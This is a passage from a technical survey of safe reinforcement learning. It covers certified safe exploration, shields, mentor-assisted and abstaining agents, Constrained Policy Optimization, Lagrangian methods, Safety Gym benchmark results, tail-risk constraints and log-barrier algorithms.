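The agent may enter a certified state only if it can reach that state in one step from those it may already enter, and can return to them through certified states only. Among the states it may enter, it identifies those where a favourable measurement would certify new states. It then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain of these and takes a measurement there.

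Moldovan and Abbeel rejected definitions of safety based on lists of states. SafeMDP can use such a list because its actions have no random outcomes, so a path that leads back once will always do so.

With high probability over the whole run, the agent never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has certified everything that a safe explorer could certify to the chosen accuracy. The theorem assumes known transitions, a safe and connected set of starting states, a correct Lipschitz constant, a bound B on the RKHS norm and bounded noise. The error bars must also be very wide, with β = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ) at measurement t, where γₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide and δ is now the probability of failure.

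For the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues set β = 2, tuned the model to the terrain, and certified states as safe directly from the error bars, without the Lipschitz constant. The simulated terrain measured 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 for caution. In 525 rounds it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that ignored the need to return got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit crossed the rim of a crater. This is good evidence that an explorer needs both the slope limit and the return requirement, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings they used.

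### Shields and safety filters

If engineers know enough about a system to work out in advance which actions are dangerous, they can build a *shield*, a separate program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before learning starts, using a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. It might require a water tank to always hold at least one litre, or a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once opened.

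The computation treats safety as a game. In each round the environment makes any move the model allows and the system responds, and the system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The shield keeps the agent in states from which the system can keep avoiding a loss. A car heading for a cliff can no longer avoid losing once its brakes can't stop it in time, so the shield has to act before then. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Since it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the safety rule holds even while the agent is acting almost at random.

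Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compare several filters of this type in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some replace an unsafe action with a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller. Others choose the nearest safe action or remove unsafe actions from the agent's options. They all allow an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and has another allowed action. By induction, an agent that starts in a safe state with an allowed action always has a verified safe action to take. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, every filter kept the agent safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

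The guarantee depends on a *conformant* model, one that covers everything the real system might do that matters for safety. The model can be much simpler than the system, but a crude model will make the filter reject some safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues say that provably safe methods can't be applied without such a model. Even with one, designers often use a weaker rule that doesn't count unavoidable harm caused by others against the agent, because no filter can stop another driver from hitting the agent's car.

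A shield provides stepwise safety, but not necessarily recoverability.

### Heaven or Hell

Each of these methods relies on the outside knowledge that García and Fernández thought necessary, whether a prior belief, a safe place to start or a model of the system. The central objection to safe exploration is that an agent without such knowledge cannot tell which untried actions are dangerous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, state this as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It cannot tell them apart beforehand or undo its choice, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

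Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic or that someone resets the agent from time to time. Some researchers judge the agent only on how well it does from its present state onwards. By that standard, an agent stuck in a bad state it can't escape is behaving optimally, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues accept the objection and give the agent a mentor. The agent may ask for help at any step, and the mentor shows what he or she would do in that state. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm instead learns to avoid irreversible states but calls for help after entering one, for example when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. It needed fewer interventions than earlier methods, but such help is useful only if someone can put the object back.

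The agent still has to know when to ask, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, points out. Both papers assume *local generalisation*, which means that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

| μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in that state. For example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray probably need the same response if they are otherwise alike.

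In the 2025 algorithm, a learning program first predicts the mentor's action. The agent then looks for an earlier state, within distance ε of the current one, where it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action. It also asks at random from time to time to train the program.

A wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, because the mentor chose the same action in a nearby state. A smaller ε reduces this added risk but leaves more states unfamiliar, so the agent has to ask the mentor more often. For a run of T steps, with states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). With this choice, the agent's total risk in excess of the mentor's shrinks towards zero as T grows.

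Their main theorem bounds regret, defined as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. They prove that regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the average regret per step and the rate of asking both tend to zero. Earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy in 2019, covered only finite sets of states, where an agent can eventually ask about every state.

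The algorithm improves only slightly on asking at every step when n is large. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. The agent must also see the full state, measure similarity between states perfectly, and know a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

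The guarantee is a form of baseline safety, with a human mentor as the baseline. The agent can therefore follow the mentor into a trap and still have low regret.

### Abstaining

A mentor for every deployed system may be too expensive. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without one. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The policy's reward is positive at the origin, which represents a fully familiar input, and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

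One theorem shows that such an agent needs caution. If extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance from the origin infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms always commit in the first round because they begin by trying every option.

Another theorem shows that in some settings no algorithm, however cautious, can make average regret tend to zero. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T, where committing might earn 1 each time or lose about LT. As in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent may miss a total reward of T by never committing, or lose a comparable amount by committing even once.

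Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut let the agent learn only inside a ball of radius ln T around the origin, and it abstains outside. They divide the ball into small cubes. The agent commits in each cube until it has enough evidence, allowing for error, that the reward there is negative, and then always abstains there. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret grows no faster than T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, plus T times the probability that an input lies more than ln T from the origin. Average regret therefore tends to zero, though slowly if there are many dimensions or many extreme inputs.

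Inside the ball, the agent is optimistic about every cube. It will make harmful choices there, but the smoothness assumption limits the damage. With L = 1 and a million rounds, ln T is about 14, so the harm from any single mistake is not much more than 14. The agent has to know L in advance, and abstaining has to be safe. Abstaining may be safe for a program that can leave a diagnosis to a doctor, but not for a drone in mid-air.

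Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that no mistake in their model is irreparable in the way that falling into a crater is, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. They suggest studying inescapable states in future work.

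## Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) and limits on average cost

Most of the methods described so far need a map of the dangers, a model of the system or a person to ask. A neural network learning to control a walking robot often has none of these. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) requires less at the start but gives a weaker guarantee. The designer supplies a cost signal and a limit d, and the robot practises. Each update to its policy should raise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost J_C at or below d. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for this problem to guarantee that every policy during training, not just the final one, nearly satisfies the constraint.

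### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

Suppose the robot has been following a policy π and the algorithm is evaluating a slightly different one, π′. Running π′ to measure its cost could be dangerous, so the algorithm has to predict the cost from data collected under π.

The prediction uses the *advantage* A(s, a). This is the extra return the agent can expect in state s if it takes action a once and then goes back to π, compared with following π all along. An identity published by Kakade and Langford in 2002 gives the exact difference between the two policies:

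J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), where s comes from ρ′ and a from π′

Here ρ′ is the distribution of states that π′ visits, with later visits counting for less. The algorithm can calculate what π′ would do in any state, but not which states π′ would reach. CPO therefore uses ρ, the distribution of states that π visited, in place of ρ′. If the two policies behave alike, they visit similar states and the error is small.

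How small depends on the *total variation distance* D between the policies' action probabilities in a state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If π brakes with probability 0.5 and accelerates otherwise, and π′ brakes with probability 0.6, then D is 0.1. Achiam and colleagues prove that the absolute differences between ρ and ρ′ add up to at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of D over the states π visits. For cost, this leads to

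J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) + 2γε_C / (1 − γ)² · E[ D ]

with s now from ρ. A_C is the advantage calculated from costs instead of rewards. To find ε_C, average A_C over the actions of π′ in each state, ignore the sign, and take the largest result. The same argument gives a lower bound for reward, with a minus sign before the last term. One batch of data can therefore limit both how far the reward might fall and how far the cost might rise. Earlier bounds of this type used the largest D in any state. The average is never larger, and it is something the algorithm can estimate from samples.

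### The update

An algorithm could maximise the lower bound on reward while keeping the upper bound on cost at or below d. Reward would then never fall and cost would never exceed the limit, provided that the first policy was within it. But when γ is close to 1, the last term is so large that the policy would hardly change. CPO drops that term and restricts the size of the change instead:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]
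subject to J_C(π) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL divergence between π′ and π ≤ δ

KL divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions. Here δ is now the step size, not a probability. The policies within δ of the current one form a *trust region*. The idea comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that has no cost limit.

This problem is still too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters, and the divergence as a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

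maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c is the current excess J_C(π) − d, and the matrix H measures how strongly the policy's behaviour responds to each change. The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat plane. CPO looks for the point with the highest reward in the part of the ellipsoid on the safe side of the plane. The solution has the form x = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, in which ν is the weight on cost and λ sets the length of the step. With one constraint, a formula gives both numbers. If the unconstrained step already lies on the safe side, ν is zero and CPO takes an ordinary TRPO step.

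If the current policy is over the limit, the ellipsoid may lie entirely on the wrong side of the plane. No permitted change would then bring the estimated cost down to d. In that case CPO makes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

The algorithm follows either kind of step with a *line search*. It checks the proposed policy using sample estimates of the cost and divergence instead of the linear and quadratic approximations, and shortens the step if the policy fails. These estimates come from states that the old policy visited, so the line search cannot catch an error caused by the new policy visiting different states.

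### How far one update can exceed the limit

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts the limit on KL divergence into a limit of √(δ/2) on the average of D. Putting this into the bound on cost gives the worst case for one CPO update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, √(2δ) is about 0.141 and the numerator is about 0.014. Dividing by (1 − γ)² = 0.0001 gives a permitted excess of about 140. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out no policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the permitted excess to about 560 with the same δ and ε_C. Their cost limits were between 0.1 and 10.

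The bound does show that the excess disappears as the steps get smaller. Reducing the bound from 140 to 1 by changing δ alone would take a step size about 20,000 times smaller, or somewhat less, because ε_C also falls as the policies become more alike. Each update starts from the current policy's actual cost and aims for d again, so the bound doesn't accumulate and has the same form after every update.

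However, the theorem covers only the exact trust-region problem, not the linear approximation, errors in estimating cost from samples, or the recovery step. Experiments are needed to show whether CPO keeps the average cost near the limit in practice.

### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but must stay in a region narrower than the circle. For the simplest agent, a point that moves on a plane, the circle has a radius of 15 and the agent must stay within 2.5 of a line through the circle's center. In Gather, the agent earns 10 for each green apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each red bomb. The point agent's cost limit in Gather was 0.1, or roughly one bomb in ten episodes. The tests also used a four-legged "ant" in both tasks and a simple humanoid in Circle.

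Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), which penalises cost and adjusts the weight of the penalty after each update. They gave PDO the same trust region and line search as CPO. They also ran plain TRPO, which exceeded the cost limits, confirming that the tasks involved a conflict between reward and safety.

CPO brought the average cost to the limit and kept it close in every environment, and almost exactly at the limit for the point agent. PDO usually ended within the limit but overshot or overcorrected along the way. In the ant's Circle task, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty weight. A very high initial penalty weight of 1,000 kept the point agent safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

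Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the ant in Circle incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

In most of these runs, a second network predicted the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO added this prediction to the cost as an extra safety margin. The main comparison plots this enlarged cost because the algorithms limited it, rather than the original cost. In a separate test, the margin almost fully compensated for CPO's approximation errors, although CPO nearly met the true limit without it.

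### A price on cost

PDO belongs to the family of *Lagrangian methods*, which replace the constrained problem with an unconstrained one:

maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. After each update, the algorithm changes the price to

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α is a learning rate. If α is 0.01 and the cost is 30 over the limit, the price goes up by 0.3. It goes down again when the cost is under the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this turns an ordinary algorithm into a constrained one with few changes to the code. (Safe RLHF later used the same device to train language models.) CPO also uses a weight on cost, ν, but calculates it from scratch at every update, so it has no learning rate for the price.

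The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, changes only after the cost has changed. While the multiplier is too low, the agent is unsafe. By the time the cost has come down, the multiplier may be so high that the agent gives up reward unnecessarily, and lowering it can start the cycle again. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed using PID control, a method from engineering, to make the multiplier also depend on how far the cost currently exceeds its limit and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances, and shows that the ordinary and PID rules for updating the multiplier have the form of special cases of its own rule.

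In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add an extra penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. The penalty is large where cost responds weakly to changes in the parameters and small where it responds strongly, since a large penalty there would overshoot. They report that CSPO returns to safety faster than other Lagrangian and penalty methods and achieves higher reward within the limit. CPO also takes the local slope of the cost into account, but they point out that working with H takes a lot of computation and that simpler methods often do as well or better.

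### Safety Gym

CPO's first author, Achiam, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019). The paper introduced Safety Gym because papers on safe exploration had used different environments and measures, which made their results hard to compare. OpenAI said in its release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), that the purpose was to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training.

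Ray and colleagues also argued that constrained reinforcement learning should be the standard formalism for safe exploration. They noted that penalties are hard to choose, and that even a penalty that makes the final policy safe does not ensure safety during training. Safety requirements also tend to have a threshold below which reducing cost further no longer matters, and a limit expresses this naturally. They rejected recoverability as a general definition of safety because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

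Critics had objected that someone still has to write the cost function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn costs from human feedback just as it can learn rewards. They conjectured that learned costs would transfer better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. The conjecture is plausible, but they did not test it.

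Safety Gym has three robots: a point, a car and a four-legged "Doggo". Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes randomly with every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Of the 27 environments, 18 have constraints. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the study limited the average cost to 25 per episode.

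The table shows results averaged over the 18 environments, as fractions of the results for PPO, a popular algorithm that ignored the costs. "Excess cost" is how far the final policy's average cost exceeds 25, and "cost rate" covers the whole of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
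| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about two-fifths of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues say this contradicts the 2017 result. They blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder. They also left out the network that predicted danger, but the omission probably explains only part of the failure, since CPO had nearly met its limits without that network in 2017.

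The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost most of their reward. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward, and CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's. The study used three training runs per environment and hand-tuned settings, so it is weak evidence of how well each method can perform at its best. It is better evidence that CPO exceeded the limit on harder tasks despite its theorem. None of these algorithms avoided harm while learning. Ray and colleagues note that methods of this type, which discard old data, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Later algorithms aim to stay within the limit throughout training.

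### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with tasks for several agents, tasks for agents that see only camera images, and a library of 16 algorithms. Most recent comparisons use its tasks and the same limit of 25, with CPO as one of the standard baselines.

In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO earned fairly high returns on four tasks but often exceeded the limit during training, much as in 2019. The Lagrangian methods also stayed above the limit, unlike in 2019. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PCPO, a variant of CPO, similarly earned higher returns than the paper's own method but found no policy within the limit. These later benchmarks do not support the claim in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) that CPO showed neural networks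 can learn control tasks while staying safe throughout training, although it is a fair summary of the 2017 experiments.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested final policies for 100 episodes each. These are their results for the point robot's easier goal task, averaged over three or four training runs:

| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst 10% |
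|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

SAC reuses old data, and FOCOPS is a trust-region method that avoids CPO's demanding calculations with H. Here only CPO met the limit on average, but it achieved very little. This is close to the reverse of the 2019 ranking. One likely reason is that a Lagrange multiplier needs time to rise, and training lasted only one million steps here, compared with ten million for the point robot in 2019.

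In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues found that much longer training did favour the Lagrangian approach. They built a faster simulator and trained seven safe-learning methods for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs each. PPO-Lagrangian kept its mean cost under the limit of 25 in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, was safe in 71% of the combinations and had the highest reward among the safe methods in eight. FOCOPS was safe in 83% and had the highest reward in six. The study did not include CPO.

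These rankings are fragile. Changing one general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods on a pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the typical margin of error on a single task was about 40% of the mean with three runs, as in the 2019 study, and 22% with five. When agents had to learn from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, even without a cost limit.

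### Rare disasters

The main objection to limits on expected cost is that a policy can meet the limit on average and still far exceed it in some episodes, as the last column of Tetteh and Fleming's results shows. CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the limit, but the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 139, more than five times the limit. The drone in the first section had the same problem on a smaller scale. A Lagrange multiplier cannot correct this, because two policies with the same mean cost produce the same multiplier.

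A defender of expected-cost limits can answer that the designer chose the wrong cost. If an episode costs 1 when a disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost without discounting is the probability of disaster, and the designer can set the limit d as low as they like. *SB-TRPO* (2025) runs CPO and nine other methods with a limit of zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations have zero probability, so the limit on average cost becomes a limit on every step.

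This is a good answer in theory but hard to apply. It takes about 30,000 episodes without a disaster to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 1 in 10,000. An algorithm that has never seen a disaster also learns nothing from a cost that is always zero, so it helps to use a cost that starts before the disaster. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, the robot receives a warning signal before it collides with anything.

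That paper also changes the constraint to limit conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. In a Lagrangian method, this makes the Lagrange multiplier react more strongly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that the average of the worst episodes is never below the average of all episodes, so each adjustment to the multiplier is at least as high as it would be under a limit on average cost. Even this constraint can allow a disastrous episode. If 99 episodes in 100 cost nothing and one costs 250, the worst ten average 25, which satisfies a limit of 25.

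Another option is to limit the probability that an episode's cost is too high. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that estimates based on counting violations, or on the worst episodes, are unreliable when violations are rare. If one episode in 1,000 goes over the limit, a batch of 100 episodes will usually contain none. The method instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using the mean and variance. This bound is conservative. For the drone, it puts the probability of exceeding the limit of 1 at no more than 0.9, when the true probability is 0.1. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the ordinary limit on the mean, without making any claim about the probability of disaster, and adds a penalty where several cost predictors disagree, which often happens with rare events.

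A stepwise alternative to limiting average cost is to give the agent a budget for each episode. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes and replaces its reward with a penalty once the budget has run out. This resembles Wachi and colleagues' conversion of an episode limit into a stepwise one, but the agent still has to learn to respect the budget. Tomilin and colleagues found that their version of Sauté RL was safe in only 25% of cases, even when judged by mean cost.

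Tetteh and Fleming tested both replies on the point robot's goal and button tasks in 38 training runs, using budgets, predictions of which states are still safe, and two ways of penalising the worst outcomes. As they tightened the constraints, reward fell to almost nothing, while the worst tenth of episodes on the goal task still had costs above about 130. No configuration came close to the limit of 25, though each was run only once, so the details are uncertain.

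The results were much better for simulated robots that had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. On three of the four robots, a method combining a tail penalty with optimistic exploration earned high rewards and kept the worst tenth within the limit in every run. On two of those three, the method worked equally well with an ordinary average penalty, and Lagrangian methods aiming for a lower average cost did as well in single runs.

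Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results depend on whether a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. A robot can run just below a speed limit, but one crossing a field of hazards may not be able to reliably find a safe route. They acknowledge that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two could be responsible. Reducing the number of hazards to one brought the worst tenth down to about 41, which was still over the limit.

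Some researchers now report how often episodes break the limit, alongside or instead of the average cost. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares its algorithm with CPO and other methods by the share of episodes over the limit. The new algorithm's share fell quickly early in training on two of the four tasks and stayed low, but the algorithm had to break the limit in some episodes first. This measure would count the drone's ten bad flights, although it treats a slight excess and a catastrophe equally.

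## Learning without exceeding the cost limit during training

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost has exceeded its limit, and the theorem behind CPO allows each update to exceed the limit by some amount. Other algorithms are designed to keep every policy they use within the limit throughout training. Nearly all of their guarantees concern expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

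### A barrier in front of the limit

An agent can stay on the safe side of a limit if it pays a penalty that starts well before the limit and grows without bound as the agent gets closer. This is the idea of the *log barrier*, which Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply to CMDPs. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, comes from work by Usmanova and colleagues on general constrained optimisation. With one constraint, it tries to maximise

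B(π) = J(π) + η log(d − J_C(π))

The policy's *margin*, d − J_C(π), is how far its expected cost is below the limit. As the margin shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls to minus infinity. The constant η sets the strength of the barrier.

LB-SGD repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction in which B rises fastest:

∇B = ∇J − η/(d − J_C) · ∇J_C

The fraction acts as a weight on cost, like λ in a Lagrangian method, but it rises before a violation instead of afterwards. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1, 1 at a margin of 0.1, and 10 at a margin of 0.01. The policy that maximises B therefore stops a little short of the limit and gives up some reward. A smaller η lets it get closer to the limit.

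The agent has no model of its environment, so it has to estimate its margin and the gradients by running the current policy repeatedly. Dividing by an estimated margin magnifies errors near the limit. For example, if the estimate is accurate to within 0.1, the true value of 1/margin is between 0.91 and 1.11 when the estimated margin is 1, but between 3.3 and 10 when it is 0.2. Ni and Kamgarpour show that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/margin⁴, so when the margin is half as large, the same accuracy takes 16 times as many runs.

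### How the step size keeps the next policy safe

The barrier is useless if an update jumps over it. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step, using a lower confidence bound α on the current margin, an upper confidence bound β on how steeply the margin changes in the direction of the step, and a known bound M on the curvature. The step can be no longer than

r = α / (√(Mα) + 2β)

Over this distance the margin can fall by at most βr + Mr²/2, which is never more than half of α. For example, if α = 0.4, β = 1 and M = 10, then r = 0.4/(2 + 2) = 0.1. The margin falls by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the next policy still has a margin of at least 0.25.

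Repeated halving keeps the margin above zero but could make it so small that estimating it takes an impractical number of runs. Ni and Kamgarpour rule this out by assuming that, close to the limit, some change of parameters moves the policy away from every nearby constraint at no less than a fixed rate. The margin then never falls below a constant times η. Without this assumption, it can be as small as roughly e^(−1/η), which is about two billionths when η = 0.05.

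The resulting theorem guarantees that, with m constraints and T updates, all the policies in the run satisfy all the constraints with probability at least 1 − mTδ. The final policy's reward is within about ε of the best possible, plus an error that depends on how flexible the class of policies is. The number of samples grows as ε⁻⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about 64 times as much data. The algorithm needs about ε⁻² updates, and each takes about ε⁻⁴ runs because η has to be about as small as ε, so the margin may be that small too.

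This bound is too large to use for planning an experiment. With one constraint, it also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10⁴⁴ when γ = 0.99. The proof also assumes that the policy stays somewhat random. Softmax policies, which convert a score for each action into a probability, violate this assumption as they become nearly deterministic, whether the scores come from a table, a linear formula or a neural network.

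Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a small grid world, where it stayed within the limit and converged to the best policy. Two competing algorithms also stayed safe, but only with hand-tuned step sizes. On a real machine, that tuning would probably involve some unsafe trial runs.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

LB-SGD makes small changes to a single policy. If there are few enough states and actions to keep a record of each, an agent can instead compute a new policy from its data. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) does this for an agent that knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. The paper's example is a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not which places are dangerous.

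C-UCRL averages the rewards and costs it has observed for each action in each state, and puts error bars around both averages. It then plans using the upper ends of these error bars. This makes an unfamiliar action look rewarding, which encourages the agent to try it, but also costly, which limits how often it can. Linear programming finds the best policy that stays within the limit at these inflated costs. As long as the error bars contain the true costs, the policy's true expected cost is also within the limit.

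One test was a bandit problem with two arms, in which the best policy pulls the more rewarding arm 75% of the time. This would be the best policy if, for example, that arm cost 0.6 on average, the other cost 0.2, and the limit was 0.5. If the agent's cost estimates had error bars of ±0.1, it would have to assume costs of 0.7 and 0.3, and could pull the more rewarding arm only 50% of the time. With error bars of ±0.02, it could do so up to 70% of the time. In the simulation, the more rewarding arm's average share of pulls never exceeded 75%.

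C-UCRL also needs a safe baseline policy, which it runs for a fixed number of steps at the start of each episode. It then runs the new policy for more steps in each successive episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it uses has a long-run average cost within the limit. Regret after T steps grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the average regret takes about 16 times as many steps.

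The baseline must sometimes try every action in every state. That is acceptable if the costs are small and only their average matters, but not if an action is catastrophic. Zheng and Ratliff also assume that, from the first episode on, some policy satisfies the limit even at the inflated costs. This assumption can fail when data are scarce. With error bars of ±0.35, even the lower-cost arm in the example has an inflated cost of 0.55, which is over the limit. In practice, they keep running the baseline until the problem has a solution.

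Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, extend the approach to unknown transitions. A wrong prediction about the next state can affect the cost of every later step, so in an episode of H steps the agent plans with

estimated cost + uncertainty about the cost + H × uncertainty about the next state

This much pessimism can stop the agent from exploring. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, combined pessimism about cost with a reward bonus for rarely tried actions. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, it kept returning to its baseline policy for long periods. DOPE keeps the bonus and adds a second kind of optimism by planning with whichever plausible transition probabilities give the best result. In Bura and colleagues' simulations, it had lower regret than the earlier algorithms. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the limit, and its regret after K episodes grows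 as √K. The agent has to know a safe baseline policy and that policy's exact expected cost.

### When violations cancel

Papers in this area often report a "total violation", which can mean two different things. Suppose an algorithm runs 100 episodes with a new policy in each. Half of the policies have an expected cost 2 above the limit, and the other half are 2 below it. Then

Σ (J_C(π_k) − d) = 0, but Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d) = 100

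If violations can cancel, the total is zero. If they cannot, it equals the number of episodes.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare LB-SGD with a 2023 algorithm by Bai and colleagues that guarantees zero violation on average over the run. This average must let policies under the cost limit offset those over it, since otherwise an average of zero would mean that every policy was safe. Several other algorithms only keep the average violation below ε, and one by Ding and colleagues (2024) guarantees that the last policy is safe but not the earlier ones.

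The algorithm by Bai and colleagues needs about ε⁻⁴ samples, and LB-SGD needs about ε⁻⁶. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration. However, both figures are upper bounds, so a better algorithm or proof might remove the gap.

The theorems for LB-SGD, C-UCRL and DOPE apply to each policy separately, so one policy's low cost can't offset another's violation. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They define violation with the maximum, as in the earlier sum that came to 100, and prove that it is zero for every policy their algorithm executes.

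Even this definition allows cancellation between episodes that use the same policy, because it considers only the policy's expected cost.

### The price of a safe start

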